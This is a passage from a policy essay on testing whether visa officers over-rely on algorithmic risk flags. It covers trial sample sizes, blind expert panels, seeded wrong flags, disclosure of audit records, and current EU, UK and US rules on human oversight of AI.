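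Decisions by the same officer tend to resemble each other, which can increase the number again. This matters most if the agency randomises officers instead of files, so that some always see flags and others never do. The required sample then grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of files per officer and ρ measures how alike one officer's decisions are. With 100 files each and a ρ of only 0.02, the factor is almost 3, and 1,560 becomes about 4,650. Randomising files within each officer's workload avoids most of this increase, because each officer then serves as her own comparison.

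These numbers are manageable for a large agency. The Home Office sent nearly 900,000 visit applications to its complex queue in the 18 months to June 2025, or about 15,600 every ten days. A small programme might need years to receive that many.

### Deciding which flags were wrong

Some flags contain factual errors that anyone can see, such as reporting no earlier visa when the passport contains one. Other flags are predictions, which nobody can check once an officer has refused the applicant. For those, the best available standard is probably the judgment of a panel of experienced officers who have more time and evidence than the original officer did, and who decide whether the applicant met the conditions of the visa.

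The panel must not know whether the officer saw the flag or what she decided, because it may then excuse refusals that it would otherwise have questioned. A panel of experienced officers will also share some of the habits of the officers it is checking. If both groups are too suspicious of young single men, the panel will call many wrong flags correct.

Panel review takes the most staff time of any part of the audit. If two panel members each spend 15 minutes per file on 15,600 files, the review takes 7,800 hours, which is between four and five officers' work for a year. An agency could reduce those hours by limiting the trial to flags about checkable facts, or by using seeded cases to measure how officers respond to wrong flags and reserving the large trial for measuring the overall effect of flags.

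### Objections to testing on real applicants

A trial that hides flags treats real people differently by chance. Hiding a wrong flag is more likely to help the applicant than harm them. But some marks help the applicant, such as Chinook's alerts for weddings and conferences, and an agency should leave those visible. It should also reopen refusals that the panel considers mistaken, whichever group the applicant was in.

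Security is a more serious concern. If an officer approves someone because the trial hid a correct warning, the harm could be much worse than that of an unnecessary refusal. The agency can exclude warnings about terrorism or serious crime from the trial, and it can delay the other flags instead of removing them. Officers in one group see the flag from the start. Those in the other group read the file, record a provisional decision, and then see the flag before making the final one, so an officer still considers every flag before a visa is issued. The auditor compares the second group's provisional decisions with the first group's final decisions. But officers who know that more information is coming may take less care over the provisional decision.

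Apart from the panel, the cost of a test depends largely on how much extra reading it requires. Hiding a visible flag adds little work, since officers would have decided those files anyway. Provisional decisions and blind reviews take more time, which is a reason to use them on samples. The agency also has to lower daily targets for the officers taking part.

Officers and managers may try to game the tests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of review quality are a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people start working to improve their score once a measure has consequences for them. An officer who knows that managers count opened documents can open every document without reading any. Reporting results for whole offices would weaken this incentive, although TSA's local tests suggest that offices also like to look good.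 Applicants are less of a worry, because knowing the size of a flag effect would not help them avoid a flag.

Hiding flags from officers during a trial can make their decisions worse only if the flags influence those decisions. An agency that refuses to run a trial for fear of worse decisions therefore ought to know how strong that influence is and whether it extends to wrong flags.

The argument works well against a flat denial of influence, but an agency could consistently give other answers. It could say that flags save time without changing results, so hiding them would only slow the work. It could say that only the queue matters, not the visible mark, which would be a reason to hide the mark and keep the queue. Or it could concede that flags inform officers and argue that they do so by the right amount. In 2017 the Home Office said only that the rating did not determine the decision,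 which is narrower than denying all influence. An agency may also accept that flags rarely matter on average and still worry about the one dangerous case in 50,000. None of these answers justifies avoiding every test, because blind reviews and seeded cases don't remove flags from real applications.

### Who should receive what

Applicants, courts, auditors and the public need different parts of the audit record. Releasing all of it to everyone would expose personal data and some rules worth keeping secret.

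| Recipient | What they should receive | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The flag and queue, any fact about her that produced them, and the officer's specific reasons | To correct mistakes such as the missed visa |
| Court | The full record of the case, with any sensitive rule shown to the judge alone | To check the reasons against what the officer saw |
| Independent auditor | Records of all cases, earlier versions of the system, and the power to run tests | To measure the flag effect and find wrong flags |
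| Public | Test methods in outline, sample sizes, agreement rates, and the flag effect for each main group of applicants | To judge whether human review works |

A judge or auditor can see warnings that concern a live investigation and thresholds that would help people evade checks, though applicants should not automatically receive either.

The auditor should be independent of the offices under test, given what happened when TSA's contractor repeated the local tests. To detect selective adherence, she also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and some of that information is legally sensitive. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, allows organisations that use AI systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Its recitals give risk-scoring tools for public permits as an example,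 and note that harmful bias can come from the actions of an organisation using a system as well as from the system's design.

TSA keeps its screeners' scores secret because they could reveal weaknesses at particular airports. A visa agency has less reason to keep national totals secret.

### What current law requires

None of the main rules in the EU, the UK or the US expressly requires an agency to measure its officers' deference.

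*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that a person who only rubber-stamps a system's output may seem to satisfy the EU's restriction on solely automated decisions while providing no meaningful oversight. The AI Act sets a higher standard for high-risk systems by requiring that people be able to oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias and to override the output.

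Awareness is a weak standard, since the students who learned about automation bias in Skitka's experiment still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the duty into a checklist of practical questions, such as whether the interface discourages over-reliance and whether more than one person oversees each case. An employer could answer those questions well without knowing how often its recruiters accept wrong outputs. A regulator might reasonably ask how anyone can show that oversight is effective without measuring it, but the article does not prescribe a test.

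Article 14 requires at least two people to verify each match separately when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Even where the requirement applies, it allows the second person to see the system's match.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent, trained overseers, monitor the system, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them, with separate rules for law enforcement. They must also keep the system's automatically generated logs, where they control them, for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. These logs could include the flag but omit the documents an officer opened in a separate case database. Six months is also short, given that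 Asencio-Cordero waited almost three years to learn why the US had refused him a visa.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them, partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late. According to the final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to make most existing systems comply, unless they significantly change the design sooner. National bodies that protect fundamental rights will be able to request the documentation that the Act requires, but those documents will not help them measure deference if nobody has had to record it.

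The gap could still narrow before then. By September 2, 2027, the European Commission must issue guidance and a template for monitoring high-risk systems after their release. AESIA also lists a European standard on logging and human oversight that is still in development. Either could include a test of how people respond to wrong outputs.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits fully automated decisions in more circumstances than before, except where they involve especially sensitive data, according to Mondaq's *UK Data Regulator Calls for Review of Automated Recruitment*. It therefore remains important to know whether a human was meaningfully involved. The ICO consulted on draft guidance about this until May 29, 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance and Sets Expectations* reports that the ICO had found many employers describing their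 recruitment tools as supporting decisions when often no human was meaningfully involved. That finding concerns private employers, but government agencies describe their tools in much the same way.

The ICO's audit toolkit comes closer to a real test. In *Human review*, the regulator expects organisations to log reviewers' decisions and the reasons for any override, set a sample size and acceptable error rates for testing the system, and give reviewers a manageable caseload. It lists "mystery shopping", which resembles a seeded case, only as an option to consider. In mystery shopping, an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

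In the US, an agency can meet the federal requirements for high-impact AI without finding out how often its officers follow wrong flags. It also does not have to test its officers before deciding that a tool is not high-impact, a decision the Department of Homeland Security made for several of its systems.
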